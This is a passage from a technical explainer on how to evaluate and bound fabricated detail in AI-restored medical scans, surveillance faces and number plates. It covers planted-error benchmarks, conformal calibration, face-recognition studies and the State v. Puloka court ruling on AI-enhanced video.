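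In a second study, two experts tried to distinguish images with planted fabrications from ordinary restorations. They were right 50.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the planted fabrications look realistic. The result also suggests that expert inspection is a poor way to find fabrications, although two experts are too few to establish this.

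The score may also be low because some of the images counted as free of fabrications contained them. The ordinary restorations came from DPS, which can fabricate details without any prompting. The same problem affects the detection figures for planted fabrications, because correctly penalising an unplanned fabrication would count as an error.

The figures for real outputs depend on hand labelling, which the first study found unreliable. Deciding whether an image contains any fabrication is probably easier than marking where it is, but SHAFE's 0.79 could still change considerably with different labellers.

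An evaluator who needs human labels should define fabrication in writing, with example images, before the readers start. At least two readers should then work separately with the reference beside each output, and a third should settle their disagreements. The report should include how well the readers agreed, since a fabrication rate means little if they couldn't agree on what to count.

### Planted errors, phantoms and repeat scans

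Evaluators can avoid some of these disputes by using cases where they already know the truth. The best source of such cases depends on what they want to test.

Planted fabrications are good for testing a detector. Because HalluGen records where it altered each image, an evaluator can count how many alterations a score detects without relying on human judgment. Developers can also use the images to train detectors that need no reference. But planted fabrications don't show how often a real system fabricates detail. All of the data set's scans show healthy adult brains, and HalluGen has difficulty altering smooth areas. It also creates extrinsic fabrications partly by changing an image's features, which may favor scores like SHAFE that measure features.

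An evaluator can test the restoration system itself by scanning a phantom, an object with a known structure. Standard phantoms contain simple shapes such as discs, wires and bars in a uniform background. These suit older reconstruction methods, but a trained network's resolution and noise can depend on the object scanned, so a network that reproduces a disc perfectly may still add a false vessel to an image of a lung.

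In *Patient-derived PixelPrint phantoms for evaluating clinical imaging performance* (2024), Im, Halliburton and colleagues 3D-printed a lung from a patient's CT scan, including hazy areas of disease. They placed it inside rings that imitated small and medium-sized patients, then used it to test a commercial reconstruction system at a wide range of radiation doses. A phantom like this lets an evaluator repeat a scan as often as necessary without exposing anyone to radiation, but it represents only one patient's anatomy.

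*Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction Methods for Photoacoustic Computed Tomography* (2026) notes that phantoms are also often expensive, and that calibration errors and noise make their ground truth less certain. It recommends simulated objects, which are cheap and known exactly. Simulated objects are also the natural choice for null-space maps, but the results apply to a real scanner only if the simulated forward model is accurate.

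*Standardized Images and Evaluation Metrics for Tomography* (2026) recommends comparing outputs with the best image a scanner could produce under perfect conditions, even when the object itself is perfectly known. No scanner recovers an object exactly, so comparing outputs with the object would count the scanner's unavoidable blur against the software.

Repeat scans show how much two genuine recordings of the same person differ. Kc and colleagues point out that even two full scans with identical settings disagree in the finest detail. The patient may also move between scans, and *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-To-Image Translation* found that PSNR and SSIM are very sensitive to small shifts. Software can realign the images, but this may blur them slightly. Repeating a CT scan also means a second dose of radiation, so repeat scans are easier to do with MRI.

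An evaluator could use a pair of full scans to find a test's false-alarm rate. Suppose sFRC flags 2% of patches when comparing two full scans, and 6% when comparing a restored scan with a full one. Noise and movement could then explain about a third of the flags. A second full scan can also help check individual flags, because a structure that appears in the restored image but in neither full scan is probably false.

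## Setting error bounds when no reference exists

Once a system is in routine use, there is usually no fuller recording to compare its output with. An evaluator can instead check how much several restorations of the same recording differ, train a detector to recognise fabrications, or work out an error bound from earlier cases that had references. Only the error bound comes with a guarantee, which covers less than it first appears to.

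### When several restorations agree

A diffusion model can restore the same recording many times, and a map of each pixel's variance across these posterior samples shows where they differ. *High Volume Rate 3D Ultrasound Reconstruction with Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes a composite image that takes each pixel from a randomly chosen sample. The composite looks normal where the samples agree and noisy where they differ, which brings back the visible warning that denoising removes. If a system produces only one restoration per recording, engineers can train a deep ensemble, which is several copies of the network trained from different random starts, and compare the outputs.

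Agreement between outputs is weak evidence that they are accurate, even though disagreement is a good reason to doubt them. Suppose every training object with a reading of 6 on the two-pixel sensor was (9, 3). A diffusion model trained on these objects will return (9, 3) every time for that reading, even when the object is (3, 9). Five copies trained on the same objects would agree with it. According to the ultrasound paper, samples vary only as much as the learned distribution does, so they can all miss a valid answer that was absent from the training data.

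Several studies have measured how well the spread among possible reconstructions predicts the real error. *Trustworthy MRI Reconstruction via Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Sparsity Prior Models* (2026) compared two approaches on 50 brain images, using 5% to 40% of the MRI data. Sampling with hand-written priors produced a correlation of 0.70 to 0.75 between spread and true error. For deep ensembles of two well-known networks, the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.40. The paper suggests that the spread from sampling reflects what the scan left undetermined, while an ensemble's spread also reflects random variation in training. Sampling took 7 to 9.5 minutes per image on a laptop.

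Ensembles can do better. In *IRSDE-Despeckle* (2026), which removes speckle from ultrasound images, the variance among five models rose with the error. The paper treats a large error with little variance as a sign of systematic failure. That diagnosis is useful during development, but users can't make it because they don't know the error.

A high correlation also doesn't show that the uncertainty estimates are the right size, because it would be the same if every estimate were ten times too small. *Diffusion Priors for Plasma Tomography* (2026) found this kind of fault in a diffusion method that reconstructs the X-ray emission of hot plasma. The method's spread closely followed the pattern of the error but was too small, so a user would have to widen the intervals.

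### Whether 90% means 90%

To test the scale, an evaluator can measure coverage, how often the truth falls inside the range a method gives. In *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024) measured coverage for five methods that remove blur and noise from small photographs. In each of 2,500 trials, they used the method's samples or probability model to construct a region that should contain the true image with a given probability, then checked whether it did.

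| Method | True image inside the 90% region | True image inside the 99% region | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method with a simple smoothness prior | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.1 |
| Total variation | 100.0% | 100.0% | 31.7 |
| CRR, a small learned prior | 91.7% | 94.1% | 32.0 |
| PnP-ULA, sampling with a trained denoiser | 90.7% | 93.1% | 33.0 |
| DDRM, a diffusion model | 0.0% | 0.9% | 43.0 |

DDRM produced by far the most accurate images, but its 90% regions never contained the true image. PnP-ULA's 90% regions contained it almost exactly as often as they should have, but its 99% regions missed it about 7% of the time instead of 1%. An evaluator should therefore check coverage at the confidence level users will rely on.

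A result of 0% may not mean a large error, because containing a whole image is a strict test. If the errors in different pixels were independent, a region that understated the typical error by 5% would almost never contain the true image. The table therefore shows that DDRM's spread was too small, but not by how much. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) supports the finding with an easier test. It used diffusion models to fill in dead regions of a particle detector, then checked only the total energy in each region. DDRM was again overconfident, while another sampler, RePaint, had much better coverage.

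Some researchers are trying to correct the spread itself. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) steers samples towards the edge of a confidence set, which improved coverage but widened the intervals. It also classifies any sample outside the set as hallucinated. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) penalises wrong coverage during training.

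Good average coverage is still not enough, because the coverage-loss paper points out that even the prior has it. A program that ignored the recording and returned random images from the right population would have perfect coverage on average, but its answers would be useless for any particular patient. Excess coverage for some recordings can also hide a shortfall for others, and the evaluator can't check coverage for each recording separately because a data set normally holds only one true object for each.

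### Detectors trained on planted fabrications

Kim and colleagues used their planted fabrications to train a small detector network that needs no reference. It takes the recording and the output and estimates whether the output contains a fabrication. They tested it on 702 images from the planted set and on the 300 hand-labelled real outputs they had used to test SHAFE.

| Test images | Chance of ranking a fabricated image above a clean one (AUC) | F1 |
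|---|---|---|
| Planted intrinsic fabrications | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Planted extrinsic fabrications | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Real outputs | 0.73 | 0.63 |

F1 combines the share of fabrications the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector that scored 63% on both would have an F1 of 0.63.

On real outputs, the detector did almost as well as the best version of SHAFE and clearly better than PSNR, although both of those need a reference. The earlier doubts about the hand labels apply here too.

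The detector would be hard to use where fabrications are rare. An AUC of 0.73 is typical of a detector that catches two thirds of fabrications and wrongly flags a third of clean images. Suppose one scan in 100 contains a fabrication. Among 10,000 scans, such a detector would correctly flag about 67 and wrongly flag 3,300, so only 2% of its alarms would be right. A scan it didn't flag would still have a 0.5% chance of containing a fabrication, compared with 1% before the test. The detector could help a hospital choose which scans to review first, but it couldn't clear a scan for use.

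More training can't remove the limit on detecting extrinsic fabrications. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients who share a recording, the detector would receive the same kind of input whether a restored lesion was real or false, so at best it could learn the probability that the lesion was real.

The detector was trained on images from the diffusion sampler DPS, yet it transferred, with some loss, to real outputs from SwinIR, EDSR and ESRGAN. This does not establish that it would transfer to unfamiliar scans. The training set contains only MRI, and Kim and colleagues leave other safety-critical fields to future work. HalluGen can also plant errors in photographs and images of industrial parts, so a developer could use it to build a training set for another field. They would need high-quality source images and a sample of labelled real failures to test the result.

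### Deriving a bound from past cases

Conformal calibration sets a bound from errors measured on held-out cases, which were not used to train the system. Suppose a hospital has 999 such patients, each with a restored scan and a full reference scan. It calculates one error score for each patient, such as the largest error in any region, and sorts the scores. If it accepts a 10% failure rate, it takes the 900th smallest score as its bound.

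The next patient has no reference, so their error is unknown. But if they resemble the earlier patients, their score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score falls within the bound if it takes one of the first 900 places, so the chance that it does is 90%.

In general, with n held-out cases and an allowed failure rate of α, the bound is the k-th smallest score, where

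k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With nine cases and a 10% failure rate, the bound is the largest of the nine scores. The method can't give a finite bound at that rate with fewer than nine cases.

The argument assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it could swap places with any of them without changing the odds. A new scanner, a software update or a different mix of patients can break this assumption. The argument assumes nothing about the network or the shape of its errors, though a poor system gets a large bound.

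The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected. With any one set of 999 patients, the long-run success rate will usually be between 88% and 92%.

A single bound for all patients is too loose for easy cases and too tight for hard ones. The evaluator can fix this by dividing each error by the system's own uncertainty estimate before sorting. If the 900th smallest ratio is 1.5, a patient with an estimated uncertainty of 2 gets a bound of 3, and a patient with an estimate of 4 gets 6. Spread and calibration work well together because spread shows where errors are likely and calibration corrects its scale. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) instead adapts the bound using the new input's nearest neighbours.

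### Intervals for pixels

Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, give every pixel an interval. A network first estimates how far the true value might lie above and below the restored one. They tried four kinds of estimate, and the best was quantile regression, which trains the network to predict a value that the true pixel should exceed 5% of the time and another that it should exceed 95% of the time. The researchers then multiply all the interval widths by a single number, λ, choosing the smallest value for which

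average share of pixels outside their intervals + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) ≤ α.

The average is over n calibration images. The square root is a safety margin for an unlucky calibration set, and δ is the accepted chance that such a set will make the guarantee fail. With 999 images and δ = 0.1, the margin is 3.4%, so an α of 10% allows 6.6% of calibration pixels to fall outside. With 50 images the margin is 15%, so this formula can't guarantee a 10% limit. The researchers used tighter formulas in their experiments.

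The guarantee limits the average share of pixels that fall outside their intervals, so it can easily hold despite a fabrication. A 10% allowance on a 256 × 256 image is about 6,550 pixels. The false vessel in the earlier PSNR example changed 100 pixels, so more than 60 such vessels could lie outside their intervals without breaking the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the intervals could fail on all the most difficult pixels, so they also check the failure rate separately for pixels with narrow and wide intervals.

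In their example of a restored knee scan, the uncertainty map is bright where the network fabricated a structure. *QUTCC* (2025) shows a similar case, in which two methods each fabricated a feature in an MRI scan and assigned high uncertainty to that area. These examples are encouraging, but they don't show how often fabrications fall in areas of low uncertainty.

Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, tested quantile regression on a much larger scale, with 689 brain scans for calibration and 558 for testing. At fourfold acceleration, the correlation between interval width and actual error was 0.91, compared with 0.69 for a simpler method that directly predicts the size of the error. For knee scans, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.24.

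The researchers blurred both maps before comparing them, to suppress noise in individual pixels. Without blurring, the brain figure fell from 0.91 to 0.39. The maps are therefore much better at showing which area is doubtful than which pixel. Calibration had to widen the network's raw intervals by 54% at fourfold acceleration and 87% at tenfold. Repeating the calibration with a half or a quarter of the scans changed the widening factor by less than 3%.

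When Giannakopoulos and colleagues added an artificial bright lesion to images at sixfold acceleration, the uncertainty rose sharply around it. This shows the method can react to unfamiliar content, but a lesion missing from the output is harder to flag because the uncertainty network receives only the restored image. If the restoration erases a lesion so completely that the image matches a healthy patient's, both patients get the same intervals. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates are unreliable when the reconstruction is confidently wrong.

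### Diffusion samples, masks and measurements

*How to Trust Your Diffusion Model* (Teneggi, Tivnan and colleagues, 2023) offers two guarantees that users could easily confuse. One takes many samples from the same recording and gives each pixel an interval that will probably contain that pixel's value in the next sample. The interval describes how much the model's outputs vary, not how close they are to the object. A model that always returns (9, 3) would meet this guarantee with intervals of zero width, even if the object were (3, 9).

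Their other guarantee does concern the true image. Using calibration images with references, they widen the intervals until the share of true pixels outside them is below a chosen limit. Earlier methods widened every pixel's interval by one common rule. Teneggi and colleagues allow several different amounts and search for the combination with the shortest average interval. They demonstrated this on faces and abdominal CT scans. Shorter intervals are more informative, but the search could shorten the average by leaving the most uncertain pixels uncovered, so an evaluator should check where the failures occur.

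Teneggi and colleagues also describe a method by Kutiel and colleagues that calibrates a mask instead of intervals. The mask suppresses untrustworthy areas, and calibration determines how much it must suppress to keep the error in the rest of the image below a limit. Someone could use this method to decide which doubtful areas to leave blank. Because the limit applies to the average error, individual errors in the visible part can still exceed it.

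If a doctor needs only one measurement from an image, the simplest approach is to calibrate that measurement directly, without averaging over pixels. The hospital measures a tumour's volume in the restored and reference scans of each of the 999 patients and sorts the differences by size. If the 900th smallest is 1.2 millilitres, it can report a new patient's volume as the measured value plus or minus 1.2 millilitres. *Metric-Guided Conformal Bounds for Probabilistic Image Reconstruction* (2024) similarly builds its bounds around a chosen metric. Giannakopoulos and colleagues describe CUTE-MRI, a system that calibrates clinical measurements to decide how long to scan.

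When a report includes several measurements, each bound must fail less often. If each of five bounds can fail 10% of the time, at least one could fail for as many as half of patients. Allowing each a 2% failure rate keeps the share of patients with any failed bound to 10% or less. With 999 calibration patients, this means using the 980th smallest difference for each measurement instead of the 900th. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) addresses how to bound several targets together.

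All of these methods need references for calibration, and some fields have none. *Self-Supervised Conformal Prediction with Equivariant Bootstrapping for Image Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) is one attempt to do without them. Thong and colleagues considered Tachella and Pereyra's earlier bootstrap method to be the most accurate available for imaging uncertainty, even when trained on measurements alone.

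### CHEM

*CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal intervals to image features instead of pixels. It represents each image as a sum of wavelets or shearlets, which are small patterns of different sizes, positions and directions. Each pattern's strength is its coefficient, and each coefficient gets its own calibrated interval. The CHEM score is the average distance by which the true coefficients lie outside their intervals, with a cap so that one extreme error can't dominate.

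A false structure usually affects many pixels but only a few wavelet coefficients. If an artifact has size ‖h‖ (the square root of its summed squares) and involves s coefficients, at least one of them must be wrong by ‖h‖/√s or more. For example, an artifact of size 8 spread evenly over 16 pixels changes each by 2, so intervals of ±3 would miss it. If four wavelet coefficients describe the same artifact, at least one is wrong by 4 or more, which is outside ±3. Li and colleagues prove that the chance of missing an artifact falls exponentially as it becomes larger or more concentrated.

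The researchers tested CHEM on galaxy images, using about 7,850 for calibration and 2,232 for testing. A U-Net trained to minimise squared error produced textures that the true galaxies lacked, and CHEM highlighted them. Two other networks showed no noticeable fabrications. Models with similar accuracy could have different CHEM scores, so the score may help a developer choose between them.

CHEM can't flag a fabrication in a new image, because calculating the score requires the true image. The score also depends on intervals that adjust to each model, so a model with uniformly large errors gets wide intervals and can score well. An evaluator should therefore consider the score together with the ordinary error, as Li and colleagues do.

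### The rare lesion

The main weakness of these guarantees is that they hold only on average across patients. Suppose 1% of patients have a rare lesion and the bound fails for all of them. A 90% guarantee allows 100 failures in a group of 1,000, so it can still hold if the bound fails for all 10 patients with the lesion and 90 others. Even a 99% guarantee, which allows 10 failures, can hold while the bound fails for every patient with the lesion.

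Including such patients in the calibration set doesn't solve the problem. Among 999 calibration patients, about 10 would have the lesion, and their errors would probably be among the largest. The 900th smallest score would be the same whether those errors were slightly above the bound or a hundred times larger.

A stricter guarantee helps if it is strict enough. At 99.5%, the bound can fail for at most 5 patients in 1,000, so it must hold for at least half of those with the lesion. But such a bound may be too wide to be useful for everyone else.

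#### Calibrating by subgroup

The direct solution is to calibrate separately on patients who have the lesion, which needs reference scans from enough of them. The table shows what a 90% bound requires if 1% of patients have the lesion.

| Lesion patients with references | Bound | Success rate for all but the unluckiest 5% of calibration sets | Patients to scan to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Largest score | At least 72% | About 900 |
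| 99 | 90th smallest | At least 85% | About 9,900 |
| 999 | 900th smallest | At least 88% | About 99,900 |

A specialist hospital could find these patients in its records much faster than by scanning everybody, provided it had kept suitable full scans.

In practice, however, nobody knows which patients have the lesion, since finding out is often the purpose of the scan. The hospital can choose which subgroup's bound to apply only from what it already knows, such as the patient's age, the scanner or the reason for referral. To protect patients with an undiagnosed lesion, it would have to give everyone the wider bound. Adapting the bound to an image's nearest neighbours has the same problem, because if a scan's lesion has been erased, its neighbours will be healthy scans.

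Coverage is still worth checking in subgroups that have too few cases to calibrate separately. *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (2026) recommends measuring coverage within separate ranges of the data as well as overall. A hospital could report coverage by diagnosis, scanner and acceleration setting, along with the number of patients in each group.

#### Bounding each region

Calibrating on the error in each scan's worst region prevents a small fabrication from being averaged away across pixels. The hospital divides each scan into regions, records the largest regional error for each of the 999 patients and uses the 900th smallest of these errors as the bound. For 90% of new patients, no region's error will exceed that bound. This needs no more patients than before, but the references must line up closely with the restored scans.

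One bound for all regions may be too wide for the easier ones. If the hospital wants separate bounds for 20 regions and a total failure rate of 10%, each region's bound can fail only 0.5% of the time, which requires at least 199 patients. Regional bounds solve the problem of averaging over pixels, but the failure rate is still an average over patients, so the bounds could fail for every patient with the rare lesion.

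#### Monitoring for drift

A calibrated bound may no longer hold after a change in scanners, software or patients. Changes in the recordings are the easiest to track because monitoring them requires no references. Wider intervals can also be a warning. When Giannakopoulos and colleagues tested their system on a sampling pattern it had not been calibrated for, both the error and the estimated uncertainty rose.

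To check the bound, the hospital needs to keep taking some full reference scans. Suppose it checks 100 patients and investigates if the bound fails for 16 or more. If the true failure rate is still 10%, chance alone will trigger an investigation about 4% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 20%, the check will detect the increase about 87% of the time. But 100 patients would include only about one with the rare lesion, so the bound could fail for every patient with that lesion and the check could miss it. The hospital would need to scan extra patients with uncommon diseases as references.

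### Using a bound to decide how much to measure

When a bound is too wide for a diagnosis, the remedy is to collect more data. *Conformalized Rate-Adaptive Sensing* (2026) addresses how much data each case needs, since some objects are harder to reconstruct than others. Giannakopoulos and colleagues suggest starting with a very fast scan and continuing only if the uncertainty is high. They set the limit at the highest uncertainty seen at fourfold acceleration. A healthy brain stayed below this limit even at tenfold acceleration. At sixfold, one abnormal brain stayed below it and two others exceeded it.

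Interval width is a reasonable basis for deciding when to scan for longer, but using it to decide when to stop is riskier, because a fast scan can miss a lesion without widening the intervals. A scanner that stopped whenever the intervals were narrow would give the shortest scans to patients whose images looked healthy, including those whose lesions the restoration had erased.

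## Handling enhanced faces and surveillance footage

Police can't record a crime again the way a hospital can repeat a doubtful scan. They may have only a single frame from a cheap camera, with no reference image and no reliable account of how the camera compressed the picture. They also need the image to show who the person is, so a realistic face isn't enough.

A face only a few pixels wide is one of the hardest cases in restoration. Nearly all faces share the same layout, so even a tiny image shows where the eyes are, which way the head is turned and roughly how light or dark the face is. But faces differ mostly in fine details, such as the shape of an eyelid or a mole, and a tiny image loses these. Its feasible set therefore contains the faces of many different people.

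### A sharp face that fits the pixels

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, enlarged face images from 16 × 16 pixels to 1,024 × 1,024, so each input pixel became a block of 4,096. Their method relies on StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic face. PULSE searches for a list z that satisfies

mismatch between shrink(G(z)) and the input ≤ ε,

where G is StyleGAN and ε is a small tolerance. The search starts from a random list and takes 100 steps, each meant to reduce the mismatch. It also keeps the list at about the same distance from zero as StyleGAN's usual random lists, because other lists often produce unrealistic faces.

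A successful PULSE output passes the data-consistency test by design. But starting from different random lists of numbers produces faces of visibly different people that all shrink to the same small image, and a viewer can't tell this from the faces. On an automatic naturalness score that needs no reference image, PULSE's faces did better than real photographs (2.47 against 3.90, where lower is better).

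In June 2020, a pixelated picture of Barack Obama spread on social media beside the sharp face of a white man that PULSE had made from it. Menon and colleagues investigated several possible causes of racial bias. The code they first released could return a face even when the search had failed, so a consistency check might have caught some errors. But the search succeeded for 79.2% of Black faces and 83.4% of white faces, a difference too small to explain what they had seen. They thought StyleGAN was the more likely cause, and cited an analysis in which 72.6% of the faces it generated were white and 10.1% were Black.

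Such a prior matters most when the image is ambiguous. A tiny image might fit a dark-skinned person in bright light and a light-skinned person in dim light equally well. A random draw from StyleGAN's matching faces would then be about seven times as likely to produce the white face, whoever was in front of the camera. More varied training images would make this error rarer, but the software still couldn't tell which individual the camera had recorded.

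GFP-GAN, described in *Towards Real-World Blind Face Restoration with Generative Facial Prior* (2021), also relies on a pretrained face generator but needs no search. The network estimates from the damaged photograph which face the generator should draw. It then uses the photograph to adjust the generator's internal features at each position, so the layout follows the photograph while the generator supplies much of the fine detail. GFP-GAN works best on faces seen from the front. To prepare a face data set, *How Private is Private?* (2026) used another program for faces turned by more than 30 degrees, because GFP-GAN gave them uneven eyes and flattened texture.

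*IQPFR* (2025) presents another face restorer but warns that no method preserves identity perfectly and that a changed face could mislead someone trying to recognise the person.

### Testing whether it is still the same person

Face recognition software can measure changes in identity. A typical system, such as ArcFace, turns each face into a list of 512 numbers and compares two lists on a scale from −1 to 1. Two photographs of the same person should score high, and photographs of different people should score near zero.

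*The Effects of AI-Driven Face Restoration on Forensic Face Recognition* (2024) describes a test of four commercial restorers, including Topaz Photo AI, on 100 blurred faces. Three recognition systems compared the blurred and restored versions with the original photographs. The restored faces matched the originals less well than the blurred ones did. However, each comparison used two versions of the same photograph, with the same pose and lighting. Police have to compare different photographs, so the test may have favored the blurred images.

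People don't seem to gain much either. In *Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?*, Velan, Fontani and colleagues (2022) shrank photographs of 30 celebrities to 20 × 20 or 32 × 32 pixels, then enlarged them eightfold with either a neural network or plain bicubic interpolation. The 126 people whose answers they kept did about 1 percentage point worse with the networks' sharper faces than with the bicubic ones, effectively no difference.

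Some individual faces showed large effects that are not visible in the average. One network, SRFlow, raised recognition of Bruce Willis by 32 points and lowered recognition of Hillary Clinton by 25, apparently because it made her look younger. Three of the study's four authors worked for Amped Software, which sells forensic imaging tools. The study also used famous faces, whereas investigators are usually trying to identify a stranger.

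Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, ran a much larger test with line-ups. Each line-up contained another photograph of the person in a source image and the five most similar photographs of other people. The software succeeded if it ranked the right person first. The researchers tried two programs that turn a face towards the camera, NextFace and CFR-GAN, and ran CodeFormer, which sharpens faces, on some of the results.

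| Treatment of the line-up photographs | FaceNet correct | ArcFace correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 89.5% |
| NextFace alone | 25.0% | 43.4% |
| CFR-GAN alone | 58.7% | 80.4% |
| CFR-GAN and CodeFormer on every line-up | 68.7% | 77.8% |
| CFR-GAN and CodeFormer on selected line-ups | 84.4% | 92.8% |

The last row overstates the benefit of selective enhancement. The FaceNet figure applies only if someone already knows which line-ups have failed. The paper attributes the ArcFace figure to a classifier that predicts failures, but that figure seems to depend on the same knowledge. Restoration fixed 31.9% of the 10.5% of line-ups that had failed, which accounts for the whole rise of 3.3 points. In the classifier's test on 48,965 samples, restoration fixed 221 line-ups and broke 31, a net gain of only about 0.4 points.

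Norman and Farid restored the line-up photographs but not the source image. Police would do the opposite, enhancing the crime image and searching for a match among unaltered mugshots. The study also used mostly photographs of celebrities, not frames from security cameras.

The most favourable result comes from Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*. They damaged photographs with blur, noise, heavy compression and other faults, then restored them with a diffusion model. Recognition rose from 29.1% to 84.5%. Dubai Police funded the work and employed three of its authors.

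These numbers may be unreliable. The study describes tests on 3,000 people, but every success rate it lists by type of damage is a multiple of 1/21, such as 4.8%, 9.5% and 33.3%. A test on 21 faces would produce this pattern. The rates before enhancement also average 31.0% instead of 29.1%, and both averages include undamaged photographs. Even if the numbers are right, real footage often has several faults at once, as Ugail and colleagues acknowledge.

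Enhancement might help more if engineers designed it for recognition instead of appearance. *Restore What Matters* (2026) reports tests on faces filmed from far away through turbulent air. Correcting the turbulence before running a standard face matcher helped little and made some results worse. A method designed for recognition improved every measure by more than 3%.

The safest way to improve an image of a face is to use more recordings of that face. In a 2018 study covered by Biometric Update's *Academic researchers develop method for improving facial recognition accuracy*, researchers averaged several real low-quality images of the same person. Both people and a commercial recognition system matched the averages more accurately than single images. Each extra frame adds measurements that repeated restorations of one frame can't provide, because they all depend on the same few pixels.

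### Number plates

Enhancement has a much better record on number plates than on faces. Velan and colleagues point out that plates are standardised, while a face is recognisable by its peculiarities. A plate's characters come from a short list and usually a known typeface, so a prior that pulls each blurred shape towards a standard character is usually pulling it towards something real.

Nascimento, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios*, filmed vehicles on a Brazilian road and collected five distant and five close images of each of 10,000 plates. They used the close images to establish the correct readings. Software read 1.7% of the distant plates entirely correctly. This rose to 31.1% after super-resolution with a network designed for plates, and to 44.7% when the readings from five images were combined by a vote on each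 character.

This is a real gain, but more than half of the final readings were still wrong. Systems have since done better on similar data. The winner of the *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (2026), which used real low-quality images and received valid entries from 99 teams, read 82.13% of plates correctly. More than one in six of its readings were wrong, and a wrong reading may match somebody else's car.

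A plate reader can reduce this risk by leaving doubtful characters blank. Krishnan and Krishnan (2026), in *HAT Super-Resolution and a PARSeq+CLIP4STR Voting Ensemble*, describe an entry to another contest, which awarded 2 points for a right answer, took away 1 for a wrong one and gave 0 for a blank. If the chance of being right is p, guessing pays when

2p − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/3.

Their system therefore left a character blank when its confidence was below 0.33. That cut-off suits a contest but is far too low for a police search. If a wrong character does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should give a character only when it is at least 95% sure. Its confidence scores would also need to be checked against plates with known numbers.

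If a restoration leaves one letter of a number plate blank, at most 26 plates fit, and police can compare those vehicles with the make and colour in the footage. A wrong letter presented as certain would exclude the right car from the search.

### Judging a match on the original image

*Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing*, a January 2026 forensic reference document hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a case in which enhancement made a search worse. A search with the original CCTV frame returned the right person's mugshot, though with a low score. After software enlarged and sharpened the frame, the search did not return that person. The processing had changed the apparent shape of the mouth and added detail and colour around the mouth and eyes.

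This is a single example and can't show how often it happens. The document acknowledges that enhancement may bring the right person into a list of candidates, but it also warns of false matches, in which an enhanced face scores highly against a stranger.

The document calls for extreme caution with generative tools but doesn't forbid them. It requires anyone deciding whether a candidate is a possible match to compare the candidate with the original image, not the enhanced one.

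This rule excludes candidates who clearly don't fit the recording, but it is much weaker when the recording is so poor that many people fit it. Suppose one person in 1,000 fits an original frame, and police search a database of a million people. About 1,000 of them will fit the frame. An enhanced version that is consistent with the frame might look like any of them, and the search will return whoever resembles it most. That person will probably pass a comparison with the original too, because the original is too poor to rule them out.

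If the examiner can't distinguish the candidate from many other people using the original, the comparison is inconclusive. The examiner should also make the comparison before seeing the enhanced face, because they could easily read its details into the blurred original.

### *State v. Puloka*

The best-known court ruling on enhanced video concerned footage offered by the defence. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges in Washington State over a 2021 shooting. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, he argued that he had tried to calm a confrontation at a bar and then fired in self-defence. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. The unaltered video was already in evidence, and the dispute was over a version processed with AI, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*.

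Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels* reports that the defence expert, a filmmaker with no forensic training, had used Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro. He testified that the Topaz software had added sharpness, definition and smoother edges. Under cross-examination, he said he didn't know what videos the software had learned from or whether it used generative AI, and he couldn't explain how its algorithm worked.

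The prosecution's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the processed video had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. He said the software had removed some information from the original images and added information that was not in them. In his view, it had also altered shapes and colours, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Washington court rules against admitting AI enhanced video as evidence*.

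The pixel count is the weakest part of this testimony, and the added and removed content was a much stronger objection. Any method that enlarges a video to 16 times as many pixels must create about 94% of them, including methods that forensic analysts accept. Bicubic interpolation differs from generative enhancement because it calculates each new pixel from its neighbours with a published formula, and another analyst can repeat the calculation exactly. Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies existing pixels, so the result still looks as coarse as the recording.

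In March 2024 the court excluded the processed video on several grounds:

- Washington courts apply the *Frye* test, which asks whether the relevant experts generally accept a new technique. The court decided that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, not filmmakers, and that they had neither accepted nor reviewed this one and could not reproduce its results.
- The video did not meet the state's standard for reliable and helpful expert evidence.
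- Any value it had was outweighed by the risk of confusing the jury and of a "trial within a trial" about how the software worked.

The trial went ahead with the original video, and the jury convicted Puloka.

The ruling came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts. It also depended on the expert being unable to explain his tool and the defence offering no validation tests. A party with test results from similar footage, recorded settings and a repeatable process would have a stronger case. *Court excludes AI enhanced videos from trial evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's Litigation Section supported the decision but thought courts might eventually accept similar technology.

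Resch, writing in the January 2026 issue of *Criminal Legal News*, knew of no published US decision approving generative enhancement of video as trial evidence. Juries may still have seen such video, because a judge can admit an exhibit without a published opinion, and no one will object to processing they haven't noticed.

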